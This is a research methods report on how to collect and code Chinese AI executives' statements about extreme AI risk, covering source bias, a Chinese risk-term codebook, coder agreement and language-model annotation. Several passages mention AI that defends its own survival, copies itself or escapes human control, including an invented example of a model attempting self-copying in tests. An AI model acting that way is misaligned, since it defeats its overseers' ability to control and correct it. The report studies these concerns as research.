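Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched for public statements from both countries that acknowledged extreme AI risks or threats to safety and security. For China, they began with 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability), and found further keywords in the results, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized statements by Chinese officials and by people at leading academic institutions that advise the government. They described their search as "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive".

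Wasil and Durgin's method suited their purpose of showing what kinds of concern existed. It is also enough to refute some sweeping claims. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to IT之家. One good counterexample is enough to refute this, and Wasil and Durgin found several, including a 2020 warning by the security researcher Fang Binxing that AI systems defending their own survival could bring disaster for humanity.

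Their collection can't show whether concern grew, however. The Chinese quotations on risk run from 2020 to 2024, and nearly all of them acknowledge some danger because the researchers searched for statements that did. The share of worried statements would therefore be close to 100% in any year. The number per year isn't a reliable measure either, because it depends on how long the researchers searched and which pages were still online. The keywords also favour speakers who use AGI vocabulary, so a founder who warned about 失控 (loss of control) in a talk on factory robots might never have appeared in the results.

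The collection contains little evidence about executives. It doesn't identify any of the Chinese people it quotes as a company leader, while the American quotations include Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. The Chinese search favoured other people, so this doesn't show that Chinese executives were silent. The chief executive of Zhipu, for example, signed a joint statement from Beijing in March 2024 that Wasil and Durgin quote, though they don't name him among its major signatories.

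### Sources and their biases

| Source | Main use | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Conference speeches | Frequent, with a firm date | Organisers choose the topic, and staff may write the text |
| Chinese-language interviews | Less scripted answers | The interviewer decides whether risk comes up |
| Internal letters and talks | What leaders tell their own staff | Outsiders see only what leaks or what the company releases |
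| Earnings calls | A regular schedule, which makes silence visible | Listed companies only, and mostly about money |
| Company reports | Comparable from year to year | Lawyers and committees write them |
| Signed declarations | A public position with a name attached | The signatory rarely chose the words, and nobody signs a declaration of unconcern |

Executives may expect outsiders to read even their internal documents, which seem like the best evidence of what they believe. In July 2026 Bloomberg obtained a memo in which Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) notes that Tang made the comments shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Zhipu gives such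 models away, so Tang had a commercial reason to object, and he may have expected officials to read the memo.

The memo is still useful because Bloomberg reported it on July 12, five days before Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai. If the memo had come out a week later, it would have looked like an echo of that speech.

A company's range of sources can also change during a study. Zhipu had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange when AGI-Next took place, and a listed company has to publish annual reports and other documents for shareholders. Including these documents could increase the amount of risk language counted for Zhipu in 2026 even if Tang and his colleagues spoke as before. Comparisons over time should therefore use only the types of source that exist for the whole period.

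### Different versions of the same remark

Xu's answer of September 17 can read differently depending on the report. According to Thorbecke, Reuters quoted him as saying that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace". Reuters' headline, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), was blunter. CFi.CN's *华为徐直军：中国AI尚未感知前沿风险 需加速追赶* (2026), a Chinese paraphrase from the same day, has Xu arguing that developers could both advance the technology and control its risks only by speeding up.

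Huawei published its own text on October 5. In the passages that IT之家 reproduces, Xu says Chinese developers "need" to speed up, but adds that he had always believed in balancing AI development against the management of its risks. He is therefore qualifying his call for speed with a concern for safety, whereas in CFi.CN's version he treats speed as a route to safety. Two coders using different versions could reasonably classify the answer differently. Huawei's text is probably the fuller one, but a recording would be better still because the company had 18 days to edit the text.

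Like the list of signals, the record of statements needs both dates, but a statement's place in the event window depends on when the executive spoke rather than when the words were published. Xu spoke three days after Framework 3.0 came out, and Huawei published his words three weeks after its release.

Researchers who rely on abridged transcripts or summaries can wrongly record an executive as saying nothing about risk. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, discussed AI that acts without waiting for a human prompt. In Geopolitechs' translation, Lin called "behavioral safety" a bigger risk than content safety and was more worried about models doing the wrong thing than saying it. ChinaTalk cut a 40-page Chinese transcript by half, and its version omits the remark. Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026) carries an AI-generated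 digest that omits it too. Its only mention of safety is a prediction by "experts" of "enhanced safety alignment".

Geopolitechs' English text isn't a safe substitute for the Chinese transcript either. It is presented as a full transcript, but some answers are shorter than in ChinaTalk's abridged version. The two translations also differ on whether Lin had been talking to people from Thinking Machines Lab or DeepMind when he described researchers as product builders. Because both are translations of a live discussion in Chinese, the researcher should code the Chinese transcript and check it against a recording.

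Companies also choose which remarks to publish. On January 27, 2026, Alibaba Cloud's WeChat account published excerpts from a discussion on the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* (2026), which translates the full discussion. The excerpts are evidence of what Alibaba Cloud wanted to promote. A researcher needs the full discussion to find out what the speakers said and what the company left out.

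Deleted posts are harder to recover, and their loss can bias a study in either direction. If a company removes old posts that clash with a new official line, the remaining posts from before the signal will match that line more closely than the full set did, and the study will underestimate the change. If the company removes alarming posts written after the signal, the study may miss executives who went further than officials wanted. Saving a copy on the day of publication prevents both problems. For earlier years, the researcher has to look for reposts and archived web pages and record when each copy was made.

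### Foreign and domestic audiences

Executives may tell foreigners what they think foreigners want to hear. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, and Tencent's Dowson Tong spoke at a session where the questioners included a Japanese founder and an economist from Oman, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*. Remarks at such events belong in the sample, but in a separate category from internal remarks such as Guo's talk to new Huawei employees. Otherwise, if executives spoke abroad more often in one year, the change in audience could be mistaken for a change in their views.

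Chinese scientists' warnings about AI do not seem to be aimed mainly at foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that most of the statements it examines were in Chinese, on local platforms, and that many were speeches to only Chinese audiences. Nobody promoted them in English. Executives have foreign customers and investors to reassure, so the finding may not apply to them. The most useful evidence would be pairs of statements that the same executive made to Chinese and foreign audiences within a few weeks of each other.

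### Scientists, investors and former executives

Scientists need their own category because official language may be following theirs. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the World AI Conference that July about AI taking charge of its own training. Such AI could exceed the limits of human prediction and control, Zheng said, according to Concordia AI. Framework 3.0 used very similar language 14 months later. Counting Zheng as an executive might mean treating a source of official language as someone who copied it.

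Some people are both executives and academics. Zhang Bo is a Tsinghua professor, and Wasil and Durgin quote him as one, but he is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for safeguarding AI systems. Logogram notes that this gives him some incentive to stress safety. Tang is a Tsinghua professor as well as Zhipu's founder and chief scientist. One rule is to count anyone with a senior post at a company in the sample as an executive, and to record their other posts in a separate column. Tang is then an executive. Zhang Bo is recorded as a scientist with a commercial interest, because RealAI is not in the sample.

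Investors and former executives speak under different constraints from people who run AI companies, because a chief executive who calls for more testing is talking about his or her own budget and release dates. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, now works for the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. In September 2026 he called for developers to put more effort into testing models' reliability and security than into extending their abilities, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

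*The State of AI Safety in China* reports that by 2024 Zhang Hongjiang, Zhang Ya-Qin and Kai-Fu Lee all supported a minimum share of staff or funding for AI safety, with figures between 10% and 20%. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, had become a dean at Tsinghua. Lee was an investor and had also founded the AI company 01.AI, so only he belongs among the executives.

### Signatures and collective texts

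In March 2024 a group of Chinese and foreign experts met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Li signed in a personal capacity, so his signature can't be taken as ByteDance's position. Zhang's signature is better evidence of an executive's view, though it doesn't show which of the five dangers worried him.

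The wording Zhang signed in Beijing more likely came from the experts' own earlier statement than from Premier Li Qiang, who had spoken of a "red line" at Davos two months before. The same series of expert meetings had already recommended "clear red lines" in October 2023, before Li's remark. The date of Zhang's signature could therefore mislead a researcher into treating it as a response to an official signal.

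The safety commitments of December 2024 raise a statistical problem. The AI Industry Alliance, an official-backed body linked to CAICT, published them with the names of 17 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that they closely mirror the international commitments made in Seoul. The companies all put their names to one text, so 17 entries would count the same words 17 times. Statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with an effective sample size:

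effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of entries and ρ is their similarity, from 0 for independent statements to 1 for identical ones. With 17 identical texts, the effective number is 17 ÷ 17, or 1.

Each company made its own decision to sign, and the researcher can record those decisions separately from the wording. However, sources appear to disagree about who signed the revised version. According to Concordia AI, a website launched for that version in July 2025 showed five new companies joining the original 17. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was absent from the second round. The website may have combined the signatories of both versions. The researcher should leave DeepSeek's position on the revised version blank until someone checks the names against each text.

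The revision also removed the original's references to AI agents and to embodied AI, such as robots. Counting every signatory separately would make it look as if about 20 companies had lost interest in agents at once, when only one document had changed.

### A sample record

The table applies these rules to ten entries chosen because they were interesting. They therefore have the same weakness as Wasil and Durgin's collection and can't show a trend. Half date from 2026, probably because recent statements are easier to find.

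| Date | Speaker and role at the time | Content | Form | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Ni Xingjun, senior vice-president, Ant Group | Nearly 20% of large-model technical staff work on ethics | Company claim | Unverified |
| Mar 2024 | Zhang Peng, chief executive, Zhipu | Five red lines for AI | Signature | Shared wording |
| Mar 2024 | Li Hang, head of research, ByteDance | Five red lines for AI | Signature | Personal capacity |
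| Dec 2024 | 17 companies | Safety commitments | Collective text | Counts once |
| Jul 2025 | Zhu Yibo, co-founder, StepFun | Future AI may deceive people and escape control | Signature | Shared wording |
| 10 Jan 2026 | Lin Junyang, technical lead, Alibaba's Qwen | Harmful actions are a bigger worry than harmful words | Panel | Translated transcript |
| 10 Jan 2026 | Yang Zhilin, chief executive, Moonshot | Fear must not halt progress towards AGI | Keynote | Summary only |
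| By 12 Jul 2026 | Tang Jie, founder, Zhipu | Safety comes from openness | Internal memo | Seen through the press |
| By 15 Sep 2026 | Guo Ping, supervisory board chairman, Huawei | AI is a growth opportunity | Talk to staff | Released by the company |
| 17 Sep 2026 | Eric Xu, rotating chairman, Huawei | Speed up, but balance development and risk | Answer to a journalist | Several versions |

Coders need the original Chinese of Ni's claim, because *The State of AI Safety in China* describes these employees' work as "ethics construction", "S&T ethics" and "ethics issues". China had set up ethics reviews for science and technology, including AI, earlier in 2023, so Ni may have been counting people who handled compliance. According to the report, the 20% figure cannot be independently verified for now, but Ant's claims are partly supported by a standard for testing the security of language models,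 whose listed lead authors all came from Ant.

Yang's entry is also difficult to attribute. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he was quoting an argument that Kimi, his company's chatbot, generated in a conversation: abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. He chose to repeat the argument on stage, so it is reasonable to record it as his position, with a note that the wording came from the model.

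## Coding risk terms in Chinese

Coders have to decide which passages in the collected statements are about harm from AI. They need a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting passages, because the Chinese terms for AI risk are everyday words with other uses. Good rules can greatly improve agreement between coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each sorted the same 100 texts by whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and advice on mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64, though some of that gain may have come from reading the same texts twice.

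The coding unit is a passage, meaning one paragraph or one answer to a question. *Slogans or Stance?* (Gong and Sun, 2026), a study of speeches from Chinese state companies, splits any paragraph longer than 600 characters. The same limit is sensible here because longer passages often cover several risks.

### Six terms

The table gives the basic rules, with invented examples. If a speaker applies a term to AI without indicating what could go wrong, coders keep the passage in the data and mark its risk as "unclear".

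| Term | Counts as a risk from AI | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 失控 (loss of control) | AI acts beyond human control: 智能体失控，绕过人工审批 ("the agent got out of control and bypassed human approval") | Runaway costs, markets or public opinion: 算力成本失控 ("computing costs are out of control") |
| 可控 (controllable) | People can stop or correct the AI: 模型可随时关停，行为可控 ("we can shut the model down at any time, so its behaviour is controllable") | Domestic supply or manageable costs: 芯片自主可控 ("independent and controllable chips") |
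| 底线 (bottom line) | A harm from AI that must never happen, or planning for the worst case: 绝不让模型自我复制，这是底线 ("we will never let a model copy itself; that is our bottom line") | A floor on profit or price: 守住利润底线 ("hold the line on profit") |
| 红线 (red line) | A use or behaviour of AI that the speaker rules out: 协助制造生物武器是红线 ("helping to make biological weapons is a red line") | Limits unrelated to AI: 负债率红线 ("the red line on debt levels") |
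| 对齐 (alignment) | Whether an AI system does what people intend: 模型没有对齐，可能欺骗用户 ("the model is not aligned and may deceive users") | Coordinating staff or matching data: 各部门对齐进度 ("departments should align their schedules") |
| 安全 (safety or security) | Harm that an AI system causes or makes easier: 模型可能帮人制造毒剂，这是安全问题 ("the model could help people make poisons, which is a safety problem") | National security in general, or workplace safety: 工厂安全生产 ("safe production in the factory") |

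For 失控 ("loss of control"), coders should ask what is out of control. Public opinion is the hard case, because the harm can come from AI while people still control the AI. A warning that AI-made rumours could send public opinion out of control (舆情失控), for example, belongs under misuse or content control. Chinese sentences also often leave out the subject. Xi's July phrase 防范失控的措施 ("measures to prevent loss of control") leaves out what might get out of control, so coders have to look back to the start of the sentence, which is about AI technology.

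可控 ("controllable") has an older use in industrial policy. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) describes industry ministry leaders who stressed that foreign networks tended not to be "controllable" and concluded that China had to build its own. If 自主 ("independent") comes just before 可控, coders should leave the passage out unless the speaker also mentions something an AI system might do.

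底线 (bottom line) needs the most care. In the Party's phrase "bottom-line thinking", it means preparing for the worst case. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, applied this idea to AI, using Chernobyl as a metaphor for a possible accident and proposing safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. When an executive says that compliance is the bottom line (合规是底线), the term means a legal minimum, and coders should mark the risk as legal compliance. They should exclude uses of 底线 that refer to profit.

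*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 aimed to guard the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The codebook should allow several risks per passage so that coders can record all three. If they had to pick one, an executive who talked only about a bottom line for social stability could get the same code as one who feared for human survival.

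红线 (red line) means nearly the same as 底线 (bottom line), but coders should record them separately because they may come from different signals. Li Qiang spoke of a red line at Davos, whereas Xi used only 底线 in his July speech. A speaker who lists what a model must not do has named a risk, but a promise to stay clear of the regulator's red lines is about legal compliance.

The meaning of 对齐 ("alignment") depends on what is being aligned, and with what. Engineers use the word for matching images to captions, and managers use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Even a passage about a model's values may be political. If the speaker wants the model to match "core socialist values", the risk being discussed is content control.

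安全 is the least useful word to count by itself. Xi used it nine times in the July speech, and at least four of those uses were about relations between countries, including a complaint about states that put their own security above others'. Counting compounds instead helps a little. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) distinguishes AI safety (人工智能安全) from network security (网络安全) and data security (数据安全), partly because AI's risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for. But 人工智能安全 also covers political censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the CAC's standards, that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. An executive who says a model passed its safety tests may mean tests like these.

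### Four questions for each passage

| Question | Codes |
|---|---|
| Which risk? | Content control; misuse; loss of human control; legal compliance; other harm, such as lost jobs; unclear. Coders may choose several |
| How severe? | 0: not stated; 1: harm to some users or one company; 2: harm across society; 3: mass death or a danger to human survival |
| Whose responsibility? | The speaker's company; other developers; government; users; nobody named |
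| Whose words? | Official phrase only; official phrase plus company detail; company detail only; a general remark in the speaker's own words |

Coders should answer each question separately, because a detailed passage isn't necessarily about a serious danger such as loss of control. Asia Society found that the Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and political content, and much less on AI escaping control. Companies can therefore give a lot of detail about content filters.

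Gong and Sun offer a good test for the fourth question. A paragraph is a slogan if it could appear unchanged in another company's speech and still read naturally. They counted a paragraph as substantive if it had at least two of five features: a specific action, a figure for resources, an observable result, a trade-off, or a particular time, place or object.

"Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) does not meet this criterion. Xi used the phrase in July 2026, and any AI company could put it in its annual report. A description of a test does meet it, because another company could not make the same statement unless it had run the same test. DeepSeek's decision to have V4 Pro tested for its ability to escape human control is an example. A statement that identifies a capability the company has withheld from the public also meets the criterion.

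Numbers alone don't make a passage specific to the company. An executive who cites 2,000 test questions updated monthly may only be restating the CAC's standards.

Stock phrases can also introduce a more substantial warning, so coders should judge the whole passage. In a comment on Framework 2.0, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that AI must remain safe, reliable and controllable, then warned of runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

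The next table applies the four questions to Wang Yingchun's comment and three invented statements. Wang is not an executive, and his comment is included only to test the codes.

| Passage | Risk | Severity | Responsibility | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable." | Unclear | 0 | Speaker's company | Official phrase only |
| "In May our model tried to copy itself in 3 of 400 tests, so we removed its server access." | Loss of human control | 0 | Speaker's company | Company detail only |
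| "We are withholding the tool that finds software flaws, because criminals could use it against hospitals." | Misuse | 2 | Speaker's company | Company detail only |
| Wang's bottom line of national security, social stability and human survival | Other harm; loss of human control | 3 | Government | Official phrase only |

Wang's comment gets the highest severity score even though it contains no company detail. An executive who repeated it would sound more alarmed than one who described the self-copying test, although the description of the test would be far better evidence of what the company worries about. That description would still need checking, since a company can invent or exaggerate details.

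### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the passages separately. Their percentage agreement can be misleading when most passages don't concern the risk in question, because two coders who always answered "no" would agree every time. Cohen's kappa, which Chang and colleagues used for their policy labels, corrects for this.

Suppose two coders read 200 passages and decide whether each is about loss of human control.

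| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 150 |

The two coders agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90%. Each answers "yes" 40 times, or 20%. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of passages and "no" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, which is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

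Executives probably talk about loss of control less often than that. If both coders said "yes" to only five passages and "no" to 175, with the same 20 disagreements, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would rise to about 86% and kappa would fall to 0.28. Nakamura and colleagues had this problem in four of the 14 political science studies they replicated. In those four, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders, was below 0.45.

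Researchers should therefore publish the full table of answers alongside kappa for each of the four questions. To get enough positive cases, they can also test the coders on an extra sample where the word 失控 is common, as long as they report that result separately.

When coders disagree, they should discuss the passage, improve the rule and try it on new passages. Some passages will remain ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range, counting all the ambiguous passages first as "no" and then as "yes". If the 20 disputed passages in the first example were all truly ambiguous, the share about loss of control would lie between 15% (30/200) and 25% (50/200). Reporting only the midpoint of 20% would hide how much the result depends on those passages.

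### Can a method tell a speaker from a slogan?

Researchers often measure corporate language with tools that don't identify whose words a passage contains. Gong and Sun tested several of these tools on 80 speeches from 2018 to 2021 by leaders of China's centrally owned state companies and officials of the agency that supervises them. The speeches came from 51 organisations, 29 of which appeared in two rounds of talks. Of those 29, 24 had a different speaker the second time and five had the same one.

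A method that detects a leader's own position should find a bigger difference between the two speeches in a pair when the leader has changed. If it detects only the company's industry or the rhetoric that every leader uses, a change of leader should make little difference. Both speeches come from the same organisation, so differences between industries can't directly produce the result.

Gong and Sun were studying "entrepreneurial spirit", which they divided into innovation, competition and cooperation, organisation and markets, social responsibility, and national mission. They split the speeches into 2,190 passages, and each method scored every passage on all five dimensions. Averaging the scores gave each speech a profile. The researchers then measured the distance between the two profiles in each pair and compared the groups using Cohen's d:

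d = (average distance when the leader changed − average distance when the leader stayed) / standard deviation within the groups

They also calculated how often a gap that large would arise by chance, by trying all 118,755 ways of choosing five pairs out of 29.

| Method | How it scores a passage | d | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Share of words that appear on a list for each dimension | 0.81 | 8.2% |
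| Topic model | Finds groups of words that tend to occur together | 0.20 | 35.3% |
| Embeddings | Turns text into numbers and compares it with a description of each dimension | 0.65 | 13.2% |
| Language model | Follows written instructions in Chinese | 1.09 | 3.4% |
| Language model, adjusted | Gives less weight to passages that look like slogans | 0.83 | 4.2% |

The topic model mostly sorted the speeches by industry, with topics such as oil, electricity and aerospace. The embeddings made all the speeches look nearly identical. The average distance was 0.0012 when the leader changed and 0.0005 when the leader stayed.

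The dictionary gave higher scores to slogans than to substantive text, despite its seemingly respectable d of 0.81. Paragraphs a human had marked as slogans averaged 0.071, against 0.054 for substantive ones. Gong and Sun also had a language model rewrite 50 substantive passages as slogans while keeping their claims. The dictionary's average score rose by about a third, while the unadjusted language model's score fell, as it should, from 0.75 to 0.62.

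A change of leader most affected how much of a speech was about the company's own actions. The language model labelled 1,419 passages as substantive and sorted them into three types. About 57% described the company's own decisions, 29% gave figures for an industry or the whole system, and 14% recounted the history of policy. Gong and Sun compared how much of each speech was about each type. A change of leader widened the distance between speeches by 0.144 for company actions, compared with 0.060 for system-wide figures and 0.051 for policy history. For AI executives, this suggests looking at what they report doing about a risk before how they describe it in general.

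The language model's result warrants caution. When Gong and Sun removed stylistic differences such as sentence length and the use of numbers, its d dropped to 0.43, and chance would produce a gap that large 22% of the time. About half of the effect may therefore reflect leaders' speaking style rather than their views. The comparison also depends on only five pairs with the same leader, one of which came from the supervising agency. Those five pairs covered two industry categories, while the other pairs covered 16. Gong and Sun think this imbalance almost certainly inflated the contrast.

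The human check was limited. One person coded 170 paragraphs from five speeches using the same slogan rule that the model received, so a good match shows that the model followed the rule, not that the rule is valid. The finding about company actions depends on labels for the type of substantive passage, which are particularly unreliable. The main model, Qwen3.5, and a DeepSeek model had a kappa of only 0.30 on these labels, although they agreed fairly well on whether a passage was a slogan, with a kappa of 0.70.

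None of the speakers ran a private AI company, and Gong and Sun left out risk-taking because leaders of state companies rarely discuss it in these speeches. Founders of private companies may speak more freely, which would make their own views easier to detect. The study is still a strong reason not to use a word list to measure what an AI executive thinks. Its design is also worth repeating at AI companies that have changed leaders.

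### Coding by language model

A full record could contain thousands of passages, so a researcher will probably want a language model to code some of them. Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence that models can do this reliably. They tested 13 models on 14 tasks, and all but the oldest model agreed with the human coders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. On the seven clearer tasks, average agreement among the humans was 0.61, while agreement between those models and the humans ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that people disagreed about.

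*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results from testing whether studies that use a model's labels reach the same statistical conclusions as studies that use human labels. Across 2,361 hypotheses and 18 models, even the most capable group of models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. Error rates were among the highest for identifying a passage's frame, which is the task in the codebook's first question, and exceeded 65% for some set-ups. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

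The two findings are compatible, although Nakamura and colleagues would object that the human labels might have been wrong. A model can agree with people on most passages and still distort a comparison if its mistakes are concentrated on one side, for instance in speeches made after a policy signal.

Knowledge of later events could bias the coding. A model that recognises Eric Xu or knows what Xi said in July 2026 may code what it expects to find. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites research on earnings calls in which telling a model to ignore later information did not fully remove the bias. The researcher should hide dates and replace the names of speakers, companies and products with placeholders. Human coders should work from the same masked text. They can mark official phrases from a fixed list, and a program can then check whether each phrase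 was already public when the executive used it.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) discusses a stronger method that also paraphrases the whole text, but here that would destroy the official wording needed to answer the fourth question. Even placeholders remove useful context. A coder who doesn't know that Zhou Hongyi founded a security company can't tell that a remark about security agents may be a sales pitch. One way to measure this effect is to have someone else read a sample with the names restored and record how many codes change.

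People should also code a random sample from every period, so that the researcher can compare the model's error rate before and after each policy signal. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction produced a rate of 30–40%. Statistical corrections reduced false positives but missed more real effects. There will probably be few enough passages containing 失控 ("loss of control") for people to read them all, and the model can search the rest for risks that executives described in other words.

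The researcher should choose the model, its exact version and its instructions before seeing any results, and publish that choice. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect just by choosing among the models and the few reworded prompts in their tests. A model that runs on the researcher's own computer is safer than an online service, whose owner may change it without notice. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also focuses on open and local models. Gong and Sun ran their model on a single workstation, and a check of 100 passages found that a repeat run gave identical slogan labels.

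Consistent labels can still be wrong. The same model marked all 28 passages of one speech as slogans, and Gong and Sun suspect it was biased against the language of the military industry. A second model from another developer could catch errors like this, and people could then review the passages the two models label differently.

Human and machine coders should both work from the Chinese original, as with the list of signals. In the July speech, Xi asked how to guarantee 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), translates this as "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), translated by Claude and edited by a person, uses "safety". A coder who read only one translation could easily assign the question to the wrong risk category.

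## Counting terms and comparing texts in annual reports

Once coders have marked the risk passages, the researcher can count them. Annual reports are convenient for this because a listed company publishes one every year on roughly the same subjects, even when its leaders have nothing new to say about AI. They are also long, repetitive and full of legal wording, so the result can depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

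### Rates and shares

The simplest useful measure is how often a term appears in a given amount of text:

rate = 10,000 × mentions ÷ characters in the text

If a company's report mentions 失控 ("loss of control") 4 times in 80,000 characters one year and 6 times in 150,000 the next, the count rises by 50% but the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per 10,000 characters. Someone who published only the count would report growing concern, even though the term made up a smaller share of the text.

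The rate can also mislead. If the extra 70,000 characters are all notes on tax and leases, the company may well have said more about AI risk in the sections where the subject could come up. The researcher should therefore count characters only in the sections where managers discuss the business and its risks. Rates are also comparable only within one language, because an English word takes several characters and a Chinese word usually takes one or two.

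Counts this small are very uncertain. If mentions occur at random, a count of 4 is compatible with a true average of about 1 to 10, and a count of 6 is compatible with about 2 to 13. As rates, those ranges are 0.14 to 1.28 and 0.15 to 0.87, so the second falls entirely within the first. The real uncertainty is larger, because a paragraph that uses a term once often uses it again.

For rare terms, it helps to ask how many companies use them at all:

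document share = documents with at least one mention ÷ all documents

One company that repeats a term fifty times can't distort the share of reports that contain it, but longer reports are more likely to include the term. If companies keep mentioning it once per 100,000 characters on average while their reports grow from 80,000 to 150,000 characters, the share will rise from about 55% to about 78%. In a sample of 12 companies, a single company moves the share by 8 percentage points.

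The third measure uses the codebook's risk categories, or frames:

frame share = risk passages coded with the frame ÷ all risk passages

In a hypothetical example, a company's report has 10 risk passages one year, including 2 about loss of human control. The next year it has 30, including 3 about loss of human control. The number of these passages rose, but their share fell from 20% to 10% because the company added many more passages about new regulations. The results should include both the number and the share. The shares for all the frames can add up to more than 100% because coders may give one passage several codes.

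### Similarity to an official text

Cosine similarity measures how closely the mix of words in a company's text matches the mix in an official one. The researcher chooses a list of words, counts each of them in both texts, and calculates:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ is the number of times word *i* appears in the company's text, and Bᵢ is the number in the official text. The result is 0 when the texts share none of the listed words and 1 when they use those words in the same proportions. Length does not affect the result, so a report that included every sentence twice would get the same score.

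The next table works through an invented case with three words: 失控, 监测 ("monitoring") and 安全 ("safety" or "security").

| Text | 失控 | 监测 | 安全 | Similarity to official text | Same, without 安全 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Company, year 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Company, year 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

For year 1, the numerator is 2 × 4 = 8 and the denominator is 3 × 4 = 12, which gives a score of 0.67. The company gets that score just by writing 安全 four times, which may have meant safety in its warehouses, and it never mentions loss of control or monitoring. Without the ambiguous word, the year 1 score is 0 and the change between the years is much clearer.

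Cosine similarity ignores word order and negation, so "we see no danger of losing control" scores the same as a warning. Swapping the two texts also gives the same number, so the score can't show who copied whom. This is a serious limitation in a field where Alibaba and Huawei help write the official standards.

A high score may also reflect an old official line. Chinese policy texts on AI repeat one another so much that a company which has reprinted the same paragraph since 2023 would look quite similar to Xi's speech of July 2026. Subtracting its similarity to an older text corrects for this:

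excess similarity = cos(company, new official text) − cos(company, older official text)

For the company with the recycled paragraph, the two scores would be about equal and the difference close to zero.

Legal wording causes trouble when a study compares companies to see whether their language is converging. Two draft listing documents from AI companies applying to the Hong Kong stock exchange, one from December 2025 and the other from April 2026, share a run of 80 Chinese characters, not counting punctuation. That is longer than the 50-character run that Framework 3.0 copied from Xi. The shared text is a disclaimer that the risks may never materialise, that the company cannot say how likely they are, and that the information is correct as of a certain date.

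To remove such disclaimers, it is safer to delete only sentences that companies were already using before the first signal in April 2023, or that also appear in filings from unrelated industries. Deleting every sentence that several companies use would also remove the slogans the study is meant to detect.

### Political language in Chinese companies' documents

The closest precedents for a study of AI risk language deal with political language in general. One of them, Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), shows that some private companies adopt official wording even when officials haven't asked them to. In 2015 the Party began requiring state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, and in 2017 the agency that supervises these companies circulated model wording. Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in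 Shanghai and Shenzhen for charter changes between 2015 and 2018. They divided the model wording into ten provisions and read each amended charter to see which it contained.

Lin and Milhaupt found 1,046 companies that had adopted some of the wording. About 143 of these were private, which is almost 6% of listed private companies. They could find no public statement from those years suggesting that private companies should follow the policy. The Party and the government first called on private companies to do so in December 2019. About 10% of the state-owned companies had not adopted the wording, although it was mandatory for them. Centrally owned companies, which are nominally closest to Beijing, complied slightly less than those owned by local governments.

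The companies also differed in how much they adopted, as a selection of the provisions shows:

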